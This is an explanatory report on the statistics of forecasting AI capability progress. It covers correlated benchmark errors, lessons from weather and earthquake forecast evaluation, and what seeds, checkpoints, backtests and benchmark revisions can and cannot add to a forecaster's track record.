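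Studies consistently find that a single factor accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores across models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks including knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

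Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included four economic benchmarks, which are meant to resemble paid professional work. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks were almost as strongly correlated with the academic ones as with each other, so adding them to a set of academic benchmarks would bring less variety than you would expect from their names.

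Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model a single capability number. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how quickly the score rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

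The formula also shows how one mistake about general progress can cause errors on every benchmark. Suppose next year's best model has a capability 0.2 units higher than a forecaster expected, which is about four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. If α_b is 2, a score she expected to be 50% will be 60%, one she expected to be 90% will be 93%, and one she expected to be 2% will be 3%. Only the first error is large enough to reveal much about their shared cause, so benchmarks that are nearly saturated or still far too hard add even less information about it than their number suggests.

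A single number for general capability doesn't fully explain how a model performs on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who is right about general progress could still be wrong on several coding benchmarks if she misjudges which developer will lead. Such errors fit neither part of our model, because related tasks share them but unrelated tasks don't.

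The common factor may have weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared scores on four benchmarks in different periods. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This is weak evidence because the later figure comes from only four models, and Zhu's 2026 result is closer to the older figures.

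### Why correlated scores don't imply correlated errors

A correlation of 0.79 between scores doesn't mean that ρ, the correlation between the forecaster's errors, is also 0.79, because progress she expected raises the scores together without adding to her errors. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which makes any two benchmarks look closely related.

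In the previous section's example, the shared error had a variance of 36 and the remaining error had a variance of 81. The correlation between errors was therefore 0.31. If expected progress adds a variance of 400 that all the benchmarks share, the correlation between scores is (400 + 36) / (400 + 36 + 81), or 0.84.

Errors can also be almost as correlated as scores. If the forecaster knew the benchmarks well enough to predict most of the benchmark-specific variation, leaving a variance of only 9, the correlation between her errors would be 36 / (36 + 9), or 0.80. The scores and their correlation of 0.84 would not change. Improving her forecasts of individual tasks would make each round a less varied test, because most of the remaining error would be shared.

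The closest substitutes for forecast errors come from studies that remove a predictable trend from the scores. Zhu reports that Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between benchmarks on an older leaderboard. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of the scores that a fitted scaling law predicted from model size. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, and the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%.

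If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.48, the average error in a round would never be worth more than about two independent errors, however many benchmarks the round included. Kearns's figure could be too high for this purpose, because it includes differences between models that were available at the same time, while a forecaster is usually trying to predict only the best score. Zhu's data have the same problem, since they include the same model with different amounts of reasoning effort. Kearns's figure could also be too low, because the trend was fitted after the results were in. A forecaster has to extrapolate the trend, and a mistake in doing so will affect every benchmark.

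Estimating ρ directly would require forecasts and results for the same kinds of tasks over several rounds, so a single round, such as AI Digest's survey for 2025, isn't enough. Until then, a range of values for ρ reflects the uncertainty better than a single value, and the correlation between scores shouldn't be used to set either end of that range.

### What seasonal weather forecasts show

Seasonal forecasting has the same structure as an annual round of AI forecasts. Each winter provides results for many places, but there is only one winter a year, and an event such as El Niño can affect many regions at once.

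Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, evaluated the system used by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They ran it on past data for every summer and winter from 1981 to 2010 and compared its probabilities with what happened in 21 land regions. The events were simple, such as a summer among the driest third. For each region and event, they fitted a straight line to a reliability diagram. A slope near 1 meant the probabilities were reliable, and a negative slope meant the event happened less often when the forecast probability was higher.

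They sorted the results into five categories, from "perfect" to "dangerously useless", and found examples of all five. Forecasts of warm winters in the Sahel were rated perfect. Forecasts of dry summers in Northern Europe were rated dangerously useless, although forecasts of cold summers there were rated perfect. A single diagram for all regions and events would have hidden these differences, which matter to a farmer deciding what to plant.

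Some of the differences could be due to chance. Rainfall alone had 84 ratings, one for each of four kinds of event in 21 regions, and all of them depended on the same 30 years. Weisheimer and Palmer warn that 30 years is not a large sample for correcting a system's probabilities, and that such corrections may not work on new data. An AI forecaster with four rounds has even less reason to correct each task separately.

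Shi, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of hindcast length on estimates of seasonal climate predictability*, tested how the number of years of data affects whether forecasts appear overconfident or underconfident. Other researchers had argued from about 20 winters of data that seasonal forecasts for the North Atlantic were underconfident. Shi and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of 5 to 40 winters from 42 winters of data for eight forecasting models. For each set they calculated a ratio that is above 1 if the forecasts are underconfident and below 1 if they are overconfident.

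With 20 winters, the ratio was often above 1. With 40, it was below 1 in every sample for all but one model. This contrast is a little less impressive than it sounds, because any two samples of 40 winters from 42 share at least 38 and are bound to give similar results. But Shi and colleagues found only minor differences when they sampled with replacement. One model's forecasts correlated with the actual winter pattern at 0.45 in 1980–2001 and −0.42 in 1960–1979, so an analyst with only the later period would have trusted the model far too much.

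Even 40 years may not be enough to settle the question. ECMWF later ran its own model on 110 years of data and found a ratio very close to 1 for the main North Atlantic pressure pattern, which suggests that the model's confidence was about right. For 1981–2009 alone, the ratio was above 1 in parts of the region. Weisheimer, Decremer and colleagues (2021), in *How confident are predictability estimates of the winter North Atlantic Oscillation?*, report that forecasting skill can vary greatly over several decades. These studies used different models, so their results aren't successive refinements of one estimate. But they show that a few decades can be an unrepresentative sample, and adding weather stations wouldn't have fixed this because they would have covered the same decades.

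### What earthquake forecasts show

Earthquake forecasting has an even higher ratio of forecasts to independent evidence. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) compared five models that predicted the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days. Each model made almost 50 million forecasts, one for each of 8,993 grid cells on each of 5,514 days. The seven-day periods overlap, so most earthquakes are counted seven times, and the total count of 1,834 represents only about 260 separate earthquakes.

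Brehmer and colleagues added up each model's scores over all grid cells to get one number per day, rather than treating the 50 million forecasts as independent. They then tested whether the daily differences between two models averaged zero, allowing for correlation between days up to six apart because of the overlap. The best model's lead over the second best was not statistically significant on this test (p = 0.12).

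Tests of earthquake forecasts add up the scores rather than the forecasts so that errors in different places don't cancel out. If a model predicts too many earthquakes in the north and too few in the south, its national total can be right even though both regional forecasts are wrong. Scoring each region first penalises both errors. Errors on different AI benchmarks can cancel out in the same way. Avoiding this would mean scoring each task separately and then averaging the scores within a round, rather than checking only whether the average benchmark result was close to the average forecast.

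The final step is much harder to copy because the test relies on many time periods. Brehmer and colleagues consider a number in the low thousands sufficient. A forecaster with four annual rounds would have only four average scores to test, whether each covered 25 benchmarks or 8,993.

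## Can many checkpoints, training seeds or repeated runs stand in for many rounds?

Checkpoints, training seeds and repeated runs can increase the number of results much faster than extra tasks can, but none of them adds another year of AI progress to the track record. Repeated runs measure an outcome more precisely, checkpoints show more of one training curve, and seeds show how much a training recipe's results vary by chance.

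### What repeated runs can measure

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs reduce the uncertainty in a benchmark score. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

where σ_b² measures how much the model's chance of success varies between problems, and μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the one that varied most. This is because the models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, which left little run-to-run variation to average out.

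Suppose a model solves half the problems on average and varies as much between runs as the median model did. The table gives the standard error of its score in percentage points.

| Runs per problem | For these 99 problems | For other problems of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.3 |

Treating the 495 results from five runs as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points. That is twice the correct figure for estimating performance on these problems, and half the correct figure for generalizing to other problems. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about this size in both directions. They used a setting that makes models answer fairly consistently, so repeated runs would help more at settings with more randomness.

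In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) found a similar limit in records of up to 10,000 attempts at each problem on two mathematics benchmarks. They treated the attempts at one problem as a correlated group, so the ceiling of 1/ρ on effective sample size applies to each problem. The correlation between attempts, ρ, ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the model and benchmark. For estimating how well a model does on such problems, 10,000 attempts at each problem therefore give about as much information as one attempt at each of twice as many problems.

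This correlation comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty. In a separate dataset with five sessions of 256 attempts, a model's success rate on the same problem hardly changed between sessions, and the estimated correlation within a problem was only 0.0007. The ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a forecast about one fixed benchmark, where further runs keep reducing the error, but only slightly. Suppose the luck of a single run accounts for 2.5 of the 9 points of remaining error in the earlier example, where the shared error is 6 points. Unlimited runs on all 25 tasks would then reduce the standard deviation of the round's average error only from 6.26 to 6.24 points.

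Repeated runs matter more for small benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the underlying score a standard deviation of 6 points, so her 90% interval extends about 10 points to each side. If the organiser scores a single run, and run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 7 points, as in the 48-problem example, only 72% of results will fall inside her intervals. She will look overconfident unless she allowed for that noise or the organiser averages several runs.

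More attempts can also change what a forecast is about. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. On average, the model solved 27% of the problems in a single attempt. Its most common answer was correct for 45%, and at least one attempt was correct for 88%. A forecast that "the model will solve half the problems" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the scoring rule, so the question should specify that rule and the number of attempts in advance.

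### Why checkpoints add little evidence

Pythia, a set of open language models, includes 154 checkpoints from each training run. A forecaster could predict the scores of later checkpoints from those of earlier ones and check every prediction. But if her curve is too low after 100,000 training steps, it will probably still be too low after 101,000. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.95 and fades geometrically with distance, the average of 154 errors is only as informative as the average of about 4.5 independent ones. If she has chosen the wrong shape of curve, the correlation may not fade at all.

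Researchers also use scaling curves to extrapolate from small models or datasets to larger ones. A common formula is y = ax⁻ᵇ + c, where y is the model's error, x is the amount of data or the model's size, and a, b and c are constants the analyst estimates. A single best-fitting curve doesn't show how wrong it might be. For example, a flat stretch could mean the model has stopped improving or that rapid improvement is still to come.

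Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, produced a probability distribution for the rest of a scaling curve. They trained a neural network on 1.6 million artificial curves with many different shapes to predict the later part of each from the earlier part. They then compared it with other methods, including Bayesian versions of the standard formulas, on 324 real curves.

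A formula can badly understate uncertainty. On 16 curves where the error falls, rises and falls again (double descent), the Bayesian version of the formula above had an average log-likelihood of −10.8, compared with 2.6 for the new method (higher is better). The new method was also better calibrated, with a mean squared calibration error of 0.083 compared with 0.239. On image classification curves, however, a Bayesian version of a more flexible formula was slightly better calibrated than the new method.

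The new method was better calibrated, but its errors were still large. On the largest dataset, with 192 curves, its mean squared calibration error was 0.062, or a typical gap of 25 percentage points between stated and observed frequencies. Some of this gap may arise because many curves contain few points, and calibration measures tend to overstate error in small samples.

The new method also isn't designed to predict sudden changes in direction that the visible part of a training curve gives no sign of. Lee and colleagues reasoned that almost anything could happen in such cases, so allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. When the network was given only the first decline of a double-descent curve, it failed to predict the rise that followed. Leaving out such changes may be a reasonable compromise for planning a training run, but a forecaster of AI progress has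 to allow for them separately. She couldn't learn how often they happen by adding more checkpoints from before the change.

Individual abilities can also appear with very little warning. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct answer on several simple tasks. That probability stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. A forecaster with a hundred checkpoints from before the jump could still conclude that the model would never learn the task.

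### What training seeds replicate

A new seed repeats the whole training run, so it comes closer to a true replication than a checkpoint or another run of a finished model. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten seeds learned to do so at each of the two largest sizes, though at different times.

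After ten successes in ten tries, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends from 69% to 100%. An average over seeds can also mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that seeds can split into a group that performs well on a task and a group that performs badly. If three seeds in ten score near 100% and the others near 0%, the average is 30%, but no seed scores close to that. A forecast for the next seed should put most of its probability near the two extremes.

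Average scores across many questions are usually more stable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with nine new seeds at each size, adding to the existing one. Baherwani and colleagues later studied these 45 new models among others. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out as unusual. But models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers.

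The spread between seeds also depends on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions became more alike across seeds again late in training, while smaller models' predictions did not. A developer who measures the spread on small models therefore can't assume it will be the same for a large one.

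### Howe's forecasts of when an ability appears

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used training seeds to test forecasts with stated probabilities. The study is a single-author preprint on small models trained on one consumer graphics card, but it is an unusually good test case because it includes forecasts for both new seeds and new training recipes.

The ability in question is induction. If a model has seen A followed by B and then sees A again, induction lets it predict that B will come next. Earlier research had found that a simpler mechanism usually forms first, a part of the model that attends to whatever came just before the current position. Howe used this precursor as an alarm:

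1. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. They all had the same configuration, meaning the same design, data source and training settings, and differed only in their seeds.
2. For each seed, Howe recorded the step at which the precursor's strength passed a fixed threshold, and the later step at which the model became clearly better at predicting repeated passages.
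3. Howe used 15 seeds to set a 90% interval for the gap between the two steps.
4. Howe then tested the interval on the other 15 seeds.

Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 steps, which was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, with a median of 975. The forecast gave the same range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm and was correct for all 15 test seeds. The forecast intervals were also sharp, at 300 steps wide compared with a full range of 1,750 steps across seeds. An alarm based on the model's overall training error ranked the seeds equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps.

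Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on two new configurations, with ten seeds each. The first had a wider model and fewer repetitions in the data, and all ten intervals contained the result. The second used a different artificial language, and nine of the ten intervals did.

The rule failed for the next changes. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the amount of data in each step, made it 2.35 times as long. A typical gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, far above the interval's upper end of 1,125. Howe explains that the rule had worked earlier because neither new configuration happened to change the overall pace of learning much.

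Looking back at 80 runs from all eight configurations, Howe found that the alarm came about 84% of the way from the start of training to the appearance of induction. The revised rule therefore multiplies the alarm step instead of adding a fixed number of steps, and predicts that induction will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. Howe finalized this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, where it was correct for all five seeds.

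The revised rule is much less sharp in the original setting. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,500. That is more than four times as wide as before, and nearly as wide as the full range of times in the original experiment. The five new results fell in a much narrower band, from 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step. A tighter rule might therefore have worked too, but five seeds from one configuration can't establish that.

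### How split-conformal intervals work

Howe set the original 90% interval with a method called split-conformal prediction. It needs a forecasting rule and a separate set of n calibration cases. The analyst calculates how far the rule missed in each case and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, she takes the error at rank

⌈0.9 × (n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and extends the interval by that amount on both sides of each new prediction. With 15 calibration cases, 0.9 × 16 is 14.4, which rounds up to 15. The interval therefore uses the largest of the 15 errors. With fewer than nine cases the required rank would exceed n, so the method couldn't give a finite 90% interval at all.

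The method assumes only that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable. The errors can follow any distribution, normal or otherwise. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 16 ranks, so the chance that it is no larger than the largest calibration error is 15/16, or about 94%.

However, 94% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives how much long-run coverage varies between them. When the interval uses the largest of 15 errors, the chance that long-run coverage is below some value c is c¹⁵. Coverage therefore has a 21% chance of being below 90% and a 3.5% chance of being below 80%. The analyst would need 128 calibration cases to be 95% sure that long-run coverage is within five points of 90%.

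The same theory shows that Howe's 15 hits in 15 weren't surprising. All 15 test results fall inside their intervals if the largest of the 30 errors belongs to one of the 15 calibration seeds, which has a probability of one half, or slightly more if errors can tie. If we take the interval as fixed and use only the test results, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true coverage runs from 78% to 100%. The result is good evidence that the intervals weren't badly wrong for new seeds with the same configuration, but it doesn't establish 90% coverage.

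### Why configurations matter more than seeds

A change of learning rate affects every seed trained with it, so if the forecasting rule fails for one seed, it will probably fail for the others too. Errors within a configuration are therefore correlated, like errors within one year's round of forecasts. Howe's 20 seeds from two new configurations tested 20 times whether the rule worked in those configurations, but only twice whether it would transfer to another one.

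In the table, a configuration is a success if at least seven of ten intervals contained the result, the standard Howe set in advance for the first new configuration. The revised rule's five hits in five count as one success.

| Claim | What has to repeat | Result | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervals cover new seeds in the original configuration | Seeds | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
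| They cover new seeds with the wider model | Seeds | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| They cover new seeds with the new language | Seeds | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| The original rule transfers to new configurations | Configurations | 2 of 2, before the learning rate and batch size changed | 16% to 100% |
| The revised rule transfers to new configurations | Configurations | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |

Even the last two rows are optimistic. Their confidence intervals assume a random sample of the configurations we care about, but Howe chose the configurations and changed only one or two settings at a time.

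Howe's false alarms followed the same pattern. Howe trained 21 models that couldn't learn induction, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The precursor alarm went off in none of them. If the 21 models were independent cases, we could be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 13%. Howe then designed a language in which the precursor was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction. A combined alarm, which also required some improvement on repeated passages, gave no false alarms in either kind of language.

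Conformal methods for grouped data make the same distinction. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) considers data such as several measurements on each of many patients. A measurement on a new patient isn't exchangeable with the pooled measurements on earlier ones, because measurements on the same patient resemble each other. One of its solutions is to draw a single measurement from each patient and apply the conformal method to those. A useful 90% interval with separately chosen upper and lower ends then needs at least 19 patients, however many measurements each patient provides.

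The interval in Howe's revised rule contains the ratios from all 80 earlier runs. If the next run were exchangeable with those 80, it would have a 79/81, or 98%, chance of falling between the smallest and largest of them. But if only the eight configurations are exchangeable, we can count just one run from each, which guarantees a chance of at least 7/9, or 78%. More seeds for each configuration wouldn't raise this guarantee.

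A developer could also train a few seeds with the new configuration before forecasting the rest. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops intervals for this situation, where some results from the new group are already available. This approach suits small models better than the largest ones because, as Howe points out, leading developers have only one run of each of their largest models.

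### Why public checkpoints can't settle the question

The public checkpoints Howe examined provide only a partial test of whether Howe's rule transfers. They include five sets from Pythia models and two from OLMo, another family of open models. The precursor formed before induction in all seven sets, which supports the basic idea that the precursor leads to induction. But each set contained only one run of its configuration, so the sets couldn't show whether seeds that formed the precursor earlier also learned induction earlier. All five Pythia models also learned induction at about the same point, after 2.1 billion tokens (units of text), which left almost no difference in timing to predict.

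The extra seeds from van der Wal and colleagues solve only part of this problem. They keep the data and training settings the same, so they can't be used to test transfer to a different learning rate or batch size. The checkpoints are also too far apart for studying induction. Pythia models process about 2.1 million tokens per step, so induction appears between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. That gap is 488 steps, compared with 300 for Howe's intervals. The seeds are more useful for abilities that appear later in training and at more varied times, such as the repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

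Small models let researchers test many configurations without waiting years for results. Howe trained 118 language models. With about the same number, a researcher could train four seeds in each of 29 configurations. If the rule succeeded in all 29, she could conclude with 95% confidence that it works in more than 90% of similar configurations. But she could only choose configurations that use methods known today, and an annual forecast also has to allow for methods not yet invented.

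## Can backtests and older evaluation rounds lengthen the record?

A forecaster with only one or two resolved rounds can try to extend her record into the past. She can run a backtest, applying her current method to the data available at an earlier date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. She can also count forecasts that people made years ago about older benchmarks or older versions of current ones. Both methods add years of AI progress to the record, which extra tasks, checkpoints and seeds can't do. But a backtester already knows how those years turned out, and an older round may not have measured the same thing as a newer one.

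### How an expanding-window backtest works

Suppose a forecaster has benchmark scores for every year from 2021 to 2025. In an expanding-window backtest, she moves the cutoff forward one year at a time:

1. She fits her method to the scores from 2021 and 2022 and forecasts 2023.
2. She adds the 2023 scores, fits the method again and forecasts 2024.
3. She adds the 2024 scores, fits it once more and forecasts 2025.

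Five years of data therefore give three tests. All three training windows include the 2021 and 2022 scores, so an unusual result in 2022 can distort every forecast. The test years would overlap too if she forecast two years ahead, as they do for live forecasts.

She could get 12 tests by dividing the same three years into quarters, but they would test an easier forecast. If scores rise 10 points a year faster than her method predicts, a three-month forecast will be only 2.5 points too low.

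### What hindsight does to the result

A live forecaster commits to a method before the outcome is known. A backtester who fits each forecast only to older data can still choose the shape of the curve, the input variable and the starting year because she knows they work. Suppose six methods all have a true typical error of 10 points, and each gets three independent tests, one per year. If the errors are normally distributed and independent across methods, the best of the six will show a typical error below 4.6 points half the time. Methods that use the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but the best method still tends to look more accurate than it is. The backtester could set aside one test year until she has chosen a method, but that leaves only two years for choosing it.

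The choice of benchmarks also depends on hindsight. Suppose a forecaster predicted a score of 60% on each of ten benchmarks. Three reached 95% and dropped out of use, while the other seven averaged 58%. Across all ten, scores averaged 9 points above her forecasts. A backtest on the seven surviving benchmarks would show scores averaging 2 points below her forecasts, and she would conclude that she had been slightly too optimistic.

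Some benchmarks used in backtests didn't exist at the cutoff. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, dates from 2024, so a backtest on it with a 2023 cutoff uses scores that nobody could have seen in 2023. Its designers also wanted it to be hard for 2024 models, so low scores for earlier models are unsurprising.

### A backtest followed by a live test

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods and then published forecasts whose target dates have since passed. Two methods predict a benchmark score directly, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The other four use one of these inputs to predict a measure of general capability, then predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure is either the first principal component of benchmark scores or an Elo rating, which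 ranks models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models.

The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The backtest's expanding window produced only three test splits. For frontier models, the two best methods had errors of 8.2 and 9.5 percentage points.

Six benchmarks in three splits give 18 combinations, but these cover only three periods of AI progress. If all benchmarks in a split shared the same error, the 95% confidence interval for a typical error of 8.2 percentage points would run from about 5 to 31 points. Three splits are too few to establish which of the two methods is better, or that either would keep its errors below 10 points in future.

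For their live forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo. They chose three benchmarks outside the backtest that test models as agents, which use tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains real software problems, Cybench contains tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning problems, where the starting code scores 0 and a human expert baseline scores 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives scores for the end of 2025, which is close enough to the forecast date of January 2026 for a comparison.

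| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Elicitation assumed | Score at the end of 2025 | Score minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | High | 80.9% | −6 points |
| Cybench | 66% | High | 82% | +16 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | Low | 1.13 | +0.40 |

The forecast and outcome in the RE-Bench row aren't directly comparable. The forecast assumed little elicitation (the prompts, tools and computing budget used to draw out a model's best performance), while the outcome is the best reported score. On SWE-bench Verified, the low-elicitation forecast was about 55%, more than 30 points below the high-elicitation one, so elicitation alone could explain much of the gap on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench score also covers only five of the seven tasks. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI points out that other models might have scored higher if tested.

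The other two results are somewhat worse than we would expect from the backtest, but they don't contradict it. If errors were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, two errors would be at least this large overall about 11% of the time. The comparison tests only the central forecasts, not their stated uncertainty.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored recent gains from letting models use more computation when they answer. It was too conservative on Cybench but too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. The median forecasts in AI Digest's survey were also too low on Cybench (62%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%), so adding them to the record would provide little independent evidence about that year.

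### Forecasting the best that a computing budget can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ran a backtest with thousands of models. They asked how well a model can perform after fine-tuning, given the computation that went into its initial training. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve, or boundary, that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation should score at or below. If q is the boundary and y is a model's score, the loss they minimised is approximately

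- 0.98 × (y − q) if the model scores above the boundary
- 0.02 × (q − y) if it scores below

A model 10 points above the boundary adds 9.8 to the loss, while a model 10 points below it adds 0.2. The fit therefore follows the strongest models without depending entirely on the best one.

One study divided models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. It fitted an S-shaped boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. On average across the six benchmarks and three tests, coverage differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computation. The S-shaped boundary's loss was also 21% lower.

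Coverage stayed within two percentage points of 98% on four benchmarks, which test general reasoning, science questions, multi-step reasoning and knowledge. A two-point error would be large here, because only 2% of models should exceed the boundary. At 96% coverage, 4% of models exceed it, which is twice the expected share, and at 100% coverage none do.

Coverage failed on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The failure was clearest in the earliest test, when too many new models exceeded the old boundary. As Zhang and colleagues note, a new training method would produce this pattern. The remedy would be to fit a new boundary, but that wouldn't correct forecasts already made.

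The number of models also overstates the evidence, because developers built many of them on the same few base models. In the first period, for example, 436 entries came from base models with at least ten entries each, and 299 of those came from two, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Models built on the same base have the same initial training computation, so they test the curve at the same point. The tests also excluded any new model whose training computation fell outside the previous period's range, so they provide no evidence about the largest new models, which forecasters of AI progress usually care about most.

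Each test also looked only about three months ahead. In a separate analysis by model size and time, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Lvl 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Part of the rise could come from training models of the same size with more computation, so it doesn't contradict the stable boundary for MMLU-Pro. But it shows that the boundary can change a lot over a longer period when a forecast holds only one input fixed.

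A longer check used 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026, about a year after the leaderboard closed. The old boundaries still lay above the best observed scores, with the main exceptions on MATH Lvl 5. This supports using the boundaries as upper limits, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate 98% quantiles, because some models should exceed a 98% quantile. With 149 independent models, the chance that none would exceed a correct boundary is below 5%. We don't know how many of these models are independent, since many again share a base model.

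The choice of benchmarks also mattered, because a backtest on the leaderboard's first version would have made the boundaries look much less stable. In that version, scores on several benchmarks jumped between the first two periods, and all the benchmarks had saturated by the third. Computation made a clear difference only on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

### When the measuring instrument changes

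Older rounds are easiest to combine with new ones if both use the same scale, but a benchmark can change while keeping the same name. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work autonomously, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured as the time a human expert would need.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, increasing the total from 170 to 228. The estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

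For example, a forecaster who starts from GPT-5's time horizon and extrapolates the trend for one year will predict about 11 hours on the old version and 25 hours on the new one. If she forecasts using the old version and an organiser resolves the forecast using the new one, she could look far too pessimistic even if she judged progress correctly.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an independent preprint from August 2026, tested whether analysts can convert results from one version to the other. Costa fitted

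log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

to seven systems with both measurements. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same number, so growth rates don't change. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A fourfold increase on the old scale would therefore become an increase of between 4.1 and 6.9 times on the new one.

Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275. The seven pairs of values in METR's January announcement give a slope of 1.26, slightly above Costa's estimate. One likely reason for the difference is that METR corrected its method in March, before Costa collected the data. Costa treats the old horizons as if they had no measurement error, although their confidence intervals are wide.

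Seven systems are too few to check the conversion closely. With seven, the test has 80% power only if the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems, if they were as noisy and as spread out as the original seven. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured under the old version, partly because some were no longer publicly available. An organiser linking two versions should therefore test enough models on both before older models become unavailable, and choose them from across the range of scores.

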